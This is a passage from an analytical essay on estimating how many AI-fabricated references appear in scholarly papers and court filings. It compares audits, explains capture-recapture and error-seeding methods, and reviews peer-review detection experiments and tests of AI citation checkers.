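| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 AI and security papers | 2020 to 2025 | Papers | Untraceable work or seriously wrong details | All 2,530 flagged references | 0.89% in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
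| Bienz and colleagues | Four high-performance computing conferences | 2021 and 2025 | Papers | Title not found at the cited location | Every reference without an exact match | None in 2021, 3.7% in 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 computing-education papers | 2021 to April 2026 | Papers | Verifiably false details, including authors | 464 candidate references | 2.3% at one 2026 conference |
| GPTZero, in The Decoder | 4,841 NeurIPS papers | 2025 | Papers | Citations GPTZero confirmed as hallucinated | Not described | 1.1% |

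In 2025, the rate that Sakai and colleagues found in computational linguistics was about 12 times the *Lancet* rate for biomedicine. Computer scientists may well cite more fabrications, since many use chatbots heavily. But when Zhao and colleagues applied a similar method to both literatures, the excess on arXiv was only about 1.4 times that in PubMed Central. ArXiv also covers mathematics and physics, and Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in computer science than in most other fields. The true ratio between computer science and biomedicine is therefore probably higher than 1.4, but it would have to be far higher to explain a factor of 12.

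### Two estimates for PubMed Central

Zhao and colleagues and the *Lancet* team both studied open-access papers in PubMed Central, so differences between fields can't explain why their results are so far apart. To compare them, both have to be in the same unit. The sample that Zhao and colleagues used has 19.2 million references in 374,807 papers, or about 51 per paper. With an excess of 0.27% in August 2025, that gives

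51 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.138 fabricated references per paper,

or about 1,380 per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* figure for the last quarter of 2025 is 51.3 per 10,000, which is 27 times lower. The gap for August is probably wider still, because the *Lancet* rate was rising during the year.

The monthly total of 8,140 gives a similar result. The *Lancet* audit covered about 65,000 papers a month on average, and 8,140 fabrications in that many papers would be 0.125 per paper.

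Missing identifiers probably account for most of the gap. An invented article has no DOI or PubMed number of its own, so a reference to it can enter the *Lancet* audit only if the reference has an identifier that belongs to another work. A chatbot may have supplied that identifier. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suggests that automatic matching by publishers or PubMed Central also sometimes gives an invented reference the identifier of a similar real work.

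The same reader describes a 2025 materials-science paper with at least nine invented references, all with DOIs that lead nowhere. The paper is not in PubMed Central, and even if it were, the *Lancet* program could not have compared those references with any record.

If missing identifiers explained the whole gap, how common would fabrications have to be among the excluded references? The team excluded 28.5 million references, or about 11.5 per paper. These would have to contain the other 0.133 fabrications per paper:

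0.133 / 11.5 ≈ 1.2%.

The rate among the references the team checked was about 0.013% in late 2025, roughly 90 times lower. A difference that large is plausible because nearly all recent journal articles have identifiers and invented ones don't, so the excluded group consists of books, reports, older works and most of the fabrications.

Automatic matching could also distort the audit's comparison of publishers. Retraction Watch reports that one unnamed publisher had more than 14 times the fabrication rate of the most selective journals. Some of that gap could exist because software attaches wrong identifiers to that publisher's references more often. Zhao and colleagues, who didn't need identifiers, found higher rates in the tenth of journals with the lowest impact and lower rates in the top tenth. Between those groups, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

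The *Lancet* filters probably also discarded some fabrications, especially through Google Scholar, where some entries come only from other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues accepted such an entry only if it had at least three mentions. If the *Lancet* program accepted any entry, it could have accepted many fabrications as real. The *Lancet* team did not measure what share of fabrications the program caught, so the number it missed is unknown.

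Slow indexing or other changes in the baseline could also have raised the unmatched rate and so inflated the excess. But these would have to account for 96% of the excess to close the gap on their own. That is very hard to reconcile with the students' hand check, which agreed with the regression within the margin of error.

Another of their results does suggest that the excess of 0.138 fabrications per paper in PubMed Central is somewhat too high. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points across their four sources. If it rose by 2 points in PubMed Central, each newly affected paper would contain an average of about seven fabrications. Other audits found far fewer, and most of the increase in PubMed Central came from papers in which at most a tenth of the references were unmatched. The figures would be more consistent if the share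 rose by well over 2 points, or if many of the extra references were in papers that already had an unmatched one.

Differences in definition matter less here than in the computer-science audits, because both teams use the title to judge whether a cited paper exists. But they may treat garbled titles differently. If a reference has a badly shortened title but its identifier leads to the right paper, the *Lancet* filters can classify the title as harmless, while Zhao and colleagues may find no match for it.

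The effects of these explanations multiply. If 80% of fabrications have no working identifier, the *Lancet* program can examine only one in five. If its filters then discard half of those, it reports one in ten. That accounts for a factor of 10, and the excess would have to be 2.7 times too high to account for the rest of the 27-fold difference. The hand check makes an error that large seem unlikely, so the *Lancet* program probably misses more than nine in ten fabrications.

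The share of papers affected also suggests that the *Lancet* count is low. Naddaf and Quill's minimum for 2025, based on cases that journalists confirmed by hand, is 1.6%, about seven times the *Lancet* rate for that year. Their sample covers more fields, but their figure is much closer to the rise of at least 2 percentage points that Zhao and colleagues found. The *Lancet* count is best read as a low minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' excess as a rough estimate that could be too high by a factor of about two.

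Topaz's team could resolve most of the disagreement by checking a random sample of the references they excluded. Checking 1,000 from late 2025 would take about 50 hours, at three minutes each. If missing identifiers explain the whole gap, about 12 of the 1,000 should be fabricated. Finding five would imply about 0.063 fabrications per paper, which is 12 times the *Lancet* figure and a little under half the estimate by Zhao and colleagues. If there were none, the rule of three would put the rate among excluded references below 0.3%. The total would then be at most about 0.04 per paper, unless the filters had discarded many more fabrications, which the team could test by checking a sample of the mismatched references that the filters cleared. Checking another 1,000 excluded references from early 2023, when most new papers had been written before ChatGPT's release, would show how common fabrications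 were before chatbots.

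## Capture-recapture: estimating the total from overlapping lists

When two teams search the same documents for fabrications, neither will find them all, but the overlap between their lists gives an idea of how many both missed. If nearly everything on one list is also on the other, there are probably few left to find, and the less the lists overlap, the more there are likely to be.

Biologists use this reasoning to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. The Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen applied this reasoning to plaice in 1896. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, trace the idea to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661. Epidemiologists use lists of patients instead of catches of fish. As *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*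 explains, merging lists that identify each case shows which cases appear twice, so nobody has to mark anything.

### From the overlap to a total

Let *N* be the unknown number of documents with a fabrication. List A contains *n*₁ of them, list B contains *n*₂, and *m* are on both. If list B is a fair cross-section of all *N* documents, the share of list B that is also on list A should be about the same as the share of all *N* that is on list A:

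*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*

and therefore

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

In an invented example of the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, list A has 120 documents, list B has 80, and 30 are on both. The estimated total is 120 × 80 / 30 = 320. Together the two lists contain 120 + 80 − 30 = 170 different documents, so about 150 are on neither list.

The overlap between the two teams' lists gives an estimate of the detection probability, which a count of caught cases alone does not. Team A caught 30 of the 80 documents that team B found, or 37.5%. If team A also caught 37.5% of all affected documents, its 120 catches imply a total of 320.

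The estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction reduces this bias:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For the example, this gives 121 × 81 / 31 − 1, or about 315. The usual formula for the variance is

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)].

The variance here is about 1,434, so the 95% interval is roughly 240 to 390. This interval allows only for chance, and the errors can easily be larger if the method's assumptions don't hold.

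### Four assumptions

*A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses*, a study of children in France, lists four conditions for a reliable estimate: a closed population, correct matching, independent sources and an equal chance of capture for every case.

A population is closed if nothing enters or leaves it between the two searches. Published papers come close to this if both teams search the same versions of the same papers. If one team searches after a journal has corrected some of the papers, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

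Matching errors have a large effect because the overlap is usually the smallest number in the formula. If someone comparing the lists recognised only 20 of the 30 shared documents, the estimate would rise from 320 to 480. Both lists must also contain only real fabrications. If half of each list were false alarms, none of them on both lists, the real fabrications would number 60 and 40, with 30 in common, and the correct estimate would be 80 instead of 320. Raw output from automated checkers is therefore useless for this purpose. The first audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* would have contributed only false alarms.

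Independence means that being on list A does not change a document's chance of being on list B. Suppose team B reads list A and copies 20 documents it had not found itself. List B grows to 100 and the overlap to 50, so the estimate falls to 120 × 100 / 50 = 240. If team B copies everything on list A, the estimate falls to 170, the number already found, which would imply that no documents were missed. The estimate rises if team B leaves out documents that are already on list A. Dropping 15 of the 30 shared documents raises it to 520.

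Lists can also depend on each other without any copying. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the practitioners who code a diagnosis for the hospital database often also notify the disease registers. A diligent doctor's patients will be on both lists and a careless doctor's on neither, which makes the estimate too low.

Unequal chances of capture have much the same effect. The literature in the first section has 1,000 crude inventions, which a check catches half the time, and 1,000 good chimeras, which it catches 1% of the time. Two separate checks would each find 510 fabrications, and about 250 of these would be on both lists. The estimate would be 510 × 510 / 250 = 1,040, but the true total is 2,000.

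An auditor can avoid this problem by making one of the lists from a random sample. Suppose people check a random tenth of the documents by hand and catch 80% of both the crude and the well-made fabrications. They find 160, of which about 41 are also among the 510 that one automated check found. The capture-recapture estimate is 510 × 160 / 41, or about 1,990. Multiplying the 160 by ten would give only 1,600, because that leaves out the fabrications that people missed. Capture-recapture corrects for those, as long as people miss crude and well-made fabrications equally often.

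### Three or more lists

With only two lists, nobody can tell from the data whether they are independent. A third list makes a partial test possible. Suppose a third team in the invented example finds 50 documents:

| | On A and B | On A only | On B only | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On list C | 12 | 13 | 8 | 17 |
| Not on list C | 18 | 77 | 42 | unknown |

We can count the documents on list C that are on neither A nor B. If A and B were independent within list C, about 9 documents (13 × 8 / 12) would be on neither, but 17 are. Lists A and B therefore overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimate of 320 is too low. Binette and Steorts similarly test estimates on subsets of the data for which the right answer is known.

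Log-linear models extend this reasoning to any number of lists. They describe the logarithm of the expected count in each cell of the table as a sum of terms:

log(expected count) = *μ* + one term *α* for each list the documents are on + one term *β* for each pair of lists they are on

A *β* of zero means that two lists are independent once the others are taken into account, and a positive *β* means that they overlap more than that. Hidden documents are on no list, so all their terms except *μ* vanish, and their expected number is *e*^*μ*. With three lists, the model has seven terms to fit to seven known cells. The estimate for the unknown cell works out as

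hidden = (on all three × A only × B only × C only) / (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only).

For the table, that is 12 × 77 × 42 × 17 / (18 × 13 × 8), or about 352 unseen documents. Adding the 187 documents seen gives a total of about 540, well above the 320 estimated from two lists.

This calculation assumes that lists A and B are as strongly related outside list C as they are within it. Dropping that assumption would require an eighth term, for all three lists together, but there are only seven counts to fit. If A and B were independent outside list C, the hidden number would be 77 × 42 / 18, or 180, and the total 367. Both models fit the seven known counts perfectly. Binette and Steorts stress that the data contain no information about which assumption is right.

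*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of model. It examined data on people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine. Lists from drug treatment, arrests and probation contained 192,551 different people. Four models fitted the counts perfectly but put the total at 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The standard rule for choosing among them selects 927,000, a figure that experts considered impossible and that is more than three times the published estimate. Adding a fourth list, from prisons, raised the best-fitting model's estimate to 1.6 million.

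Referrals are one likely reason. Courts put people arrested for possession on probation, and both the police and the probation service send people to treatment. Someone referred from one list to another was found only once, so their presence on both lists doesn't help estimate how many people are still unknown. Jones and colleagues call such cases "precaptured".

Lists of fabrications would have the same problem. The dental paper from the first section would appear in both a list of PubPeer reports and a list of journal corrections, but the journal corrected it after Cabanac had reported it. Comparing PubPeer reports with publishers' notices would mostly measure how often publishers act on complaints.

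### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao derived a minimum for the hidden number that doesn't require every item to be equally easy to find. It uses only the number of items seen exactly once, *f*₁, and exactly twice, *f*₂:

hidden ≥ *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

Suppose independent readers report fabrications, and each affected document receives reports at its own rate *λ*. Its chances of receiving none, one or two reports are *e*^−*λ*, *λe*^−*λ* and *λ*²*e*^−*λ*/2. If *λ* is the same for all documents, the expected number of unreported documents equals *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the expected numbers with one and two reports. If *λ* varies, the expected number of unreported documents is larger than this, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

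If readers report 200 documents once and 40 twice, at least 200² / (2 × 40) = 500 more should be hidden, subject to chance error. For a small number *t* of separate lists, the bound is multiplied by (*t* − 1)/*t*, and the lists should be about equally good. In the mixed literature of crude inventions and chimeras, only one of the two checks found 520 of the fabrications and both found another 250, so the bound is 520² / (4 × 250), or about 270 hidden. The total is again 1,040, which is correct as a minimum because the true total is 2,000.

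Chao's bound still depends on independent reports. A reader who sees that someone has already reported a paper on PubPeer has little reason to report it again. If 20 of the 40 documents that would have had two reports get only one for this reason, 220 documents have one report and 20 have two, and the "minimum" rises from 500 to 1,210. An analyst could therefore overstate the number of hidden fabrications while believing the estimate is conservative.

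### Software inspections and modern slavery

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a program after inspection. If two inspectors find 20 and 15 defects, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30, of which they have found 25. A manager can have the inspectors work separately, so independence is easier to arrange than with official records. Subtle defects still make the estimate too low.

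A journal could do the same by giving the same reference lists to two checkers who don't confer. Most audits with two reviewers don't do this. In Denny and colleagues' audit, for example, the second reviewer saw only references that the first had failed to verify, so the overlap cannot show how many fabrications the first passed as genuine.

The best-documented dispute about the method concerns victims of modern slavery in the UK. The statistician Bernard Silverman produced the government's published estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims in 2013, using six lists kept by police forces, charities and others. The lists contained 2,744 potential victims, and only 252 of them were on more than one list. Silverman began with a model in which the lists were independent, then added a term for a pair of lists when that term improved the fit and was statistically significant.

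Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, objected that the published interval ignored the uncertainty about which terms to include. They refitted a five-list version with terms for all ten pairs of lists. The estimate hardly changed, from 11,313 to 11,233, but the 95% interval widened from 9,889–13,063 to 6,155–20,761. They also objected to leaving out terms for three or more lists, which the data were too sparse to test. They noted that several agencies might notice careless traffickers and none might notice competent ones. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for counting victims.

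Kevin Bales, who had worked with Silverman on the UK estimate, and researchers who had made similar estimates elsewhere replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). The critics welcomed the letter in *Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) and noted its case for the value of estimating the number of victims in richer countries, though an estimate can be badly needed and still be unreliable.

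Silverman's later work supports part of the criticism. *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) reports that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers, and that all existing methods were unstable on real data, sometimes dramatically. With a stricter significance threshold, the six-list estimate rises from 11,400 to 14,200. Silverman proposed a new method that he found more stable, though it still needs care. Binette and Steorts found that slightly changing another method's threshold widened the UK interval from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000.

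Results for the Netherlands differ even more. Whitehead and colleagues cite two estimates for 2014, 17,812 and 7,840 victims, with 95% intervals that are far apart. Capture-recapture may still be useful, but a narrow interval from a few sparse lists deserves little trust. Rights Lab's *Modern slavery prevalence estimation in the UK*, a later review for the UK's anti-slavery commissioner, evaluates capture-recapture alongside surveys and newer methods.

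### Lists of AI fabrications

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI fabrications. The most promising lists come from automated checks that are then confirmed by hand. The lists must cover the same papers, which rules out some obvious pairs. Sakai and colleagues searched about 742,000 references in computational-linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025, while ACL's own check covered papers accepted in 2026, so the two lists can't overlap.

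Badalova and Mayr compare the *Lancet* audit with the one by Zhao and colleagues, but only by their totals. The teams could also compare individual references without checking any more, because students working with Zhao and colleagues have already checked 100 unmatched references from PubMed Central by hand. Suppose 70 of these don't exist. If the *Lancet* program finds only one fabrication in 27, as the gap between the two estimates suggests, its list should contain two or three of the 70. If it finds one in three, its list should contain about 23.

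The result would not cover real titles with invented authors, which neither method can detect.

The method could also be applied to NeurIPS papers from 2025. GPTZero's list contains 51 of them, and Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely fabrications in each of about 240. If 40 papers were on both lists, the estimated total would be 51 × 240 / 40, or about 306. Someone would first have to confirm the likely fabrications, and both lists would have to include papers with just one fabrication.

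### Fabrications that cannot enter any list

With enough lists, a fabrication that is hard to find may turn up on one of them. But we can't tell from the overlaps whether there are also fabrications that have no chance of being on any list.

This is decisive for court filings because the public lists depend almost entirely on what judges write. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, includes cases where a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It expressly does not track fake citations beyond those cases.

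Suppose 10,000 filings cite an invented case, and judges mention 500 of them in published judgments. One tracker finds 400 of the 500 and another, working separately, finds 300, with 240 in common. The capture-recapture estimate is 400 × 300 / 240 = 500, which is correct for the filings mentioned in published judgments but only a twentieth of the total. Adding more trackers that search published judgments would make the estimate more precise, but it would still leave out the other 9,500 filings.

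Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes how a senior prosecutor in England decided in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. Her written record of the decision referred three times to an appeal judgment that does not exist. The boy's lawyers challenged the decision in the High Court, received the record on 7 October and found the false citation, which the judges described in their judgment of 29 October. If nobody had challenged the decision, the citation could not have reached a list compiled from judgments.

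Many judgments are also unavailable. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks UK cases, says his entries may be only a small part of the total because many lower-court decisions are never published, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026) in the Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес, which relays a Guardian report. News coverage occasionally supplies a missing case. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) mentions an incident reported by the Guardian for which he had not found a judgment. But journalists also learn of many cases from judgments, so press reports add only a little.

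### Comparing two UK lists

Lee's tracker reached 100 entries on 28 October 2026. A month later, Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reported that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found at least 25 affected cases from 2026 in published judgments. The published account describes only a handful of these cases and does not name them all, so nobody outside the Bureau can yet count how many also appear in Lee's tracker.

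The lists would also need trimming before comparison. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents across the UK, and warns that entries are not necessarily separate judgments. The Bureau counted only cases in England and Wales, but included other problems with AI, such as a police officer using Microsoft's Copilot to write a tear-jerking victim statement. The dates matter too, because the High Court published its judgment about the prosecutor the day after Lee's tracker reached 100.

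Only 26 of Lee's 100 entries come from the High Court, Court of Appeal, County Court or Family Court, and most of the rest are from tribunals. VinciWorks' *The increasing legal liability of AI hallucinations* gives a total of 24 UK incidents at the end of November 2025, so perhaps three quarters of Lee's entries are newer. If the Bureau left out tribunals, the comparable part of the tracker may therefore have about 20 cases. The table applies Chapman's formula to lists of 20 and 25.

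| Cases on both lists | Share of the Bureau's cases on the tracker | Different cases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 25 | 25 |
| 15 | 60% | 30 | 33 |
| 10 | 40% | 35 | 49 |
| 5 | 20% | 40 | 90 |

These totals cover only published judgments that mention a problem with AI, and they are probably too low even for those. Readers send judgments to Lee, and they are more likely to notice a case that has been in the news. The Bureau's journalists may also have used the tracker, which the Guardian had mentioned three weeks before it published the Bureau's count. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) confirm that both the Lincoln–Petersen and the Chapman estimates are too low when being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other.

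The overlap would be more useful for judging how complete the tracker is. Lee's count rose from 76 to 100 in eight weeks, either because judges were mentioning more false citations or because he and his readers were finding more of the judgments that mention them. If the tracker already had most of the cases that the Bureau found independently, better searching could explain only a little of any further growth.

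## Measuring the chance that a fabrication is caught

Comparing lists gives the detection probability only for fabrications that could have appeared on a list. An editor who plants fabrications knows how many there are to find, so the share that reviewers find directly measures the detection probability.

Software engineers call this error seeding, and Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it around 1970. Someone inserts *S* errors into a program. Testers who don't know where they are find *s* of them, along with *n* errors that were already there. If the testers are equally good at finding both kinds, the number of errors the program originally had is about

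*N* = *n* × *S* / *s*.

Suppose an editor plants 50 fabricated references in manuscripts before peer review and removes them afterwards. The reviewers notice 10 of the 50, and also six fabrications that were already in the manuscripts. The estimated detection probability is 20%, so the manuscripts originally contained about 30 fabrications. With only 50 planted references, the 95% interval for the detection probability is 11% to 33%, so the original total could be anywhere from 18 to 53, before allowing for chance variation in how many of them the reviewers noticed. If reviewers catch only 5% of fabrications, the editor would have to plant about 1,800 references to measure that rate to within a fifth of its value.

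### What reviewers miss

Medical journals have run experiments like this since the 1990s, though with flaws in research methods instead of fake references. In a *JAMA* trial, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, or 25%. The trial also tested whether reviewers found more weaknesses if they didn't know the authors' names or had to sign their reports, but neither made any difference.

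Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) invented a paper with 10 major and 13 minor errors for the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who reviewed it found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the largest of these experiments, Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008) sent three papers, each with nine major errors, to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33% of the major errors. Training some of the reviewers between papers helped only slightly.

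Some reviewers are evidently much more thorough than others, so the chance that a manuscript's errors are caught depends on who reviews it. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. It would be about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of spotting each error.

Reviewers who liked a paper found fewer of its errors. Baxt and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection had identified 39% of the major errors, while those who recommended acceptance had identified only 17%. In Schroter and colleagues' study, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed its biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. Journals mostly publish papers that their reviewers liked, so the average detection probability is too high for errors in published papers.

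Experiments of this kind can also underestimate what reviewers notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in a *BMJ* experiment that planted eight errors in a paper. She wrote to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws, said the paper was unpublishable and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. They never asked, so her score was presumably three out of eight. Fake references would be undercounted in the same way if one were enough for rejection, because a reviewer who found one would have no reason to look for the rest. It is therefore safer to count the manuscripts in which reviewers find at least one planted reference than to count the references they find.

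The 25% to 34% detection rate from these trials is probably too high for fake references. Reviewers expect to assess a study's methods, but most of the reviewers Xu and colleagues surveyed don't check references thoroughly. In the same survey, 74.5% of respondents rated peer review "not very effective" or "ineffective" at catching citation errors. A lower detection rate makes a large difference when several people review a paper. If three reviewers each independently have a 30% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one does is 66%, compared with 6% if each has a 2% chance.

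### Planted errors in legal briefs

The most detailed seeding experiment with citations, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), tests whether AI systems, rather than people, can check legal citations. Its test set, LePhantomCite, contains 1,300 excerpts. The researchers took 1,000 of them from US federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half. The other 300 are statements by language models about what real cases decided, which the researchers checked by hand. The full set has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error.

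The researchers tested five models on 390 of the excerpts. Each model worked as an agent that could search the web and CourtListener, the free database of court opinions, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, catching 84.4% of the errors overall:

| Error | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 100% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | 100% |
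| The quotation differs from the original | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% |

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an earlier post by the same researchers, gave a detection rate of 82.8% overall but only 18.2% for wrong page numbers. Page numbers are hard to check because they often come from commercial publishers, and free databases may not include them.

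The 100% catch rate for non-existent cases is uncertain because the other models' percentages imply that the test contained only 31 such cases. Catching all 31 is compatible with a true rate as low as 91%.

Liu and colleagues also tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in the company's agent software, Claude Code. It caught 29 of the 31 non-existent cases (93.5%) and 62.8% of all errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct, compared with 40.8% of GPT-5's. Models released since then may well catch more errors and flag them more accurately. GPT-5's low precision would be a bigger problem in practice. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong, but errors are much rarer in real briefs, so nearly all of GPT-5's flags there would be false alarms.

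Planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones. To make a non-existent citation, the researchers invented a series of law reports, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A program can reject that without searching for the case, because no such series exists. A chatbot is more likely to name a real series and a plausible volume. Liu and colleagues describe a real filing that cited a Pennsylvania case but gave it the number of a New York case in Westlaw, a commercial legal database.

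LePhantomCite contains few fabricated citations with Westlaw or Lexis numbers, because the researchers did not alter any citation that was missing from CourtListener, and most of the missing ones have those numbers. The test set has 132 citations that are missing from CourtListener, all genuine. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them from other sources and wrongly flagged 25%, which is about 33 of the 92 it did not confirm. It left most of the rest undecided or unchecked. If it treated fabricated Westlaw citations like the genuine ones it did not confirm, it would catch only about a third of them.

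The excerpts are also short, with a median of two citations each, while the longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of excerpts, which caused more than a third of the misses the researchers analysed. A full brief would be harder to check unless the agent had many more steps. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, as fabrications are in real briefs, than when they expect it in every second excerpt.

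Some planted errors are probably harder to spot than natural ones. The researchers altered quotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, so "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". An invented quotation that resembles nothing in the opinion should be easier to spot.

GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers themselves had made, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. The seeding formula could use these to estimate how many mistakes the lawyers made in total, but only if GPT-5 detected a missing letter as reliably as a different case name, which is unlikely.

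The detection probability in court also depends on how often someone runs the program, not just on its sensitivity. If clerks ran a perfect checker on one brief in ten, the detection probability would be 10%, plus whatever judges and opponents noticed in the other nine.

### Following fabrications from one stage to the next

Researchers can also measure detection without planting fabrications, by finding existing ones at one stage of publication and checking how many reach the next. Zhao and colleagues used this method to obtain the survival rates in the first section. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv pass moderation, and 85.3% of those in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions.

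The team had 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in those manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. If that ratio and the 78.8% of fabrications that got past moderators describe the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references, so rejecting the same share at random would have let about 94% of fabrications through. Moderators did considerably better without auditing references, presumably because authors who paste in fake references tend to write papers with other problems.

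The bioRxiv figure could understate or overstate how often fabrications are caught. It covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it leaves out any that journals rejected because of their references. But authors also drop references during revision for other reasons. If 10% of genuine references also disappeared between preprint and publication, 90% of fabrications would survive without any checking, and the observed 85.3% would mean that checking removed only about 5% of them. The team could measure this by counting how many genuine references disappeared from the same papers.

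Multiplying the two figures gives

0.788 × 0.853 ≈ 0.67,

which suggests that about two thirds of fabrications survive both moderation and journal review. This is only an illustration. The 78.8% comes mostly from physics, mathematics and computer science, and the 85.3% from biology. Even within one field, the correct calculation is

chance of surviving both = chance of surviving moderation × chance that a survivor of moderation also survives review.

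Multiplying the average rates at which fabrications get past each stage underestimates how many get past them all. Suppose half of all fabrications are crude, with a 60% chance of getting past each stage, and half are convincing, with a 95% chance. The average for a single stage is 77.5%, and squaring it gives an estimate of 60% for two stages. The correct figure is 63%, because most of the fabrications that get past the first stage are convincing and so more likely to get past the second. The error grows with each stage added to the calculation.

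These survival rates can be reconciled with Grounded AI's experience that its program flags about ten times as many suspicious citations in submissions as in published work, if journals remove most fabrications by rejecting the manuscripts that contain them. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts with 100 fabrications and publishes 300. If the rate per paper is ten times lower in the published papers, they contain three fabrications. At 85.3% survival, the accepted manuscripts contained about 3.5 when they arrived, so the other 96 or 97 were in rejected manuscripts, which their authors can still submit elsewhere.

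### What conferences and journals find in submissions

Conferences have tested submissions on a larger scale than journals. For ICLR 2026, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check. About 1,000 of the 19,525 submissions contained a flagged citation. Area chairs checked the flags, programme chairs rechecked them all, and at least three people reviewed each affected paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication but declined to tell *Nature* how many there were. The number can't exceed 779 (4.0% of submissions), because ICLR rejected that many papers without a full decision for all reasons combined. This limit doesn't cover affected papers that their authors withdrew first.

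GPTZero had published a much higher figure while the papers were still under review. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* (Esau, Shmatko and colleagues) reports a scan of 300 submissions that found an obvious fabrication in 50, or 17%. At that rate, about 3,250 of the 19,525 submissions would contain one. The company predicted only "100s", so it probably did not regard the 300 as a random sample. It also counted real papers listed with the wrong authors as fabrications.

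Each of the 50 papers had three to five reviewers, most of whom missed the fake references. But GPTZero selected cases that nobody had reported, so we cannot use them to calculate how likely reviewers are to catch a fake reference. The 53 accepted NeurIPS papers that Ansari analysed have the same problem, because they exclude any paper that NeurIPS rejected after a reviewer spotted a fake reference.

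The ICLR list shows that a paper with fake references can be much more likely to be rejected than to have those references detected. Only four of the 50 papers had an average score of 6 or more out of 10, though two of those averaged 8. ICLR accepted 27.4% of all submissions, so reviewers would probably have rejected most of the 50 as weak, even without noticing the fake references.

Sakai and colleagues found a similar pattern in computational linguistics, where suspicious references were more common in submissions than in accepted papers. They could examine only submissions whose authors had agreed to publish them as preprints, and they did not confirm the suspicious references by hand.

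Journals' figures vary just as much. Frontiers, a Swiss publisher, flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, but these problems include citations of irrelevant or retracted work, and some flags are wrong. Alison Johnston rejected 25% of about 100 submissions to the *Review of International Political Economy* in January 2026 because of fake references. Even if January was a typical month, the 95% interval with so few manuscripts is roughly 17% to 34%.

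These are all counts of caught cases, so they have the problem described in the first section. If Johnston's check catches half of the manuscripts with fake references, 50% of her submissions had them; if it catches nearly all, close to 25% did. To find out which, someone would have to check a sample of the manuscripts that passed.

### Separating how often people fabricate from how often they are caught

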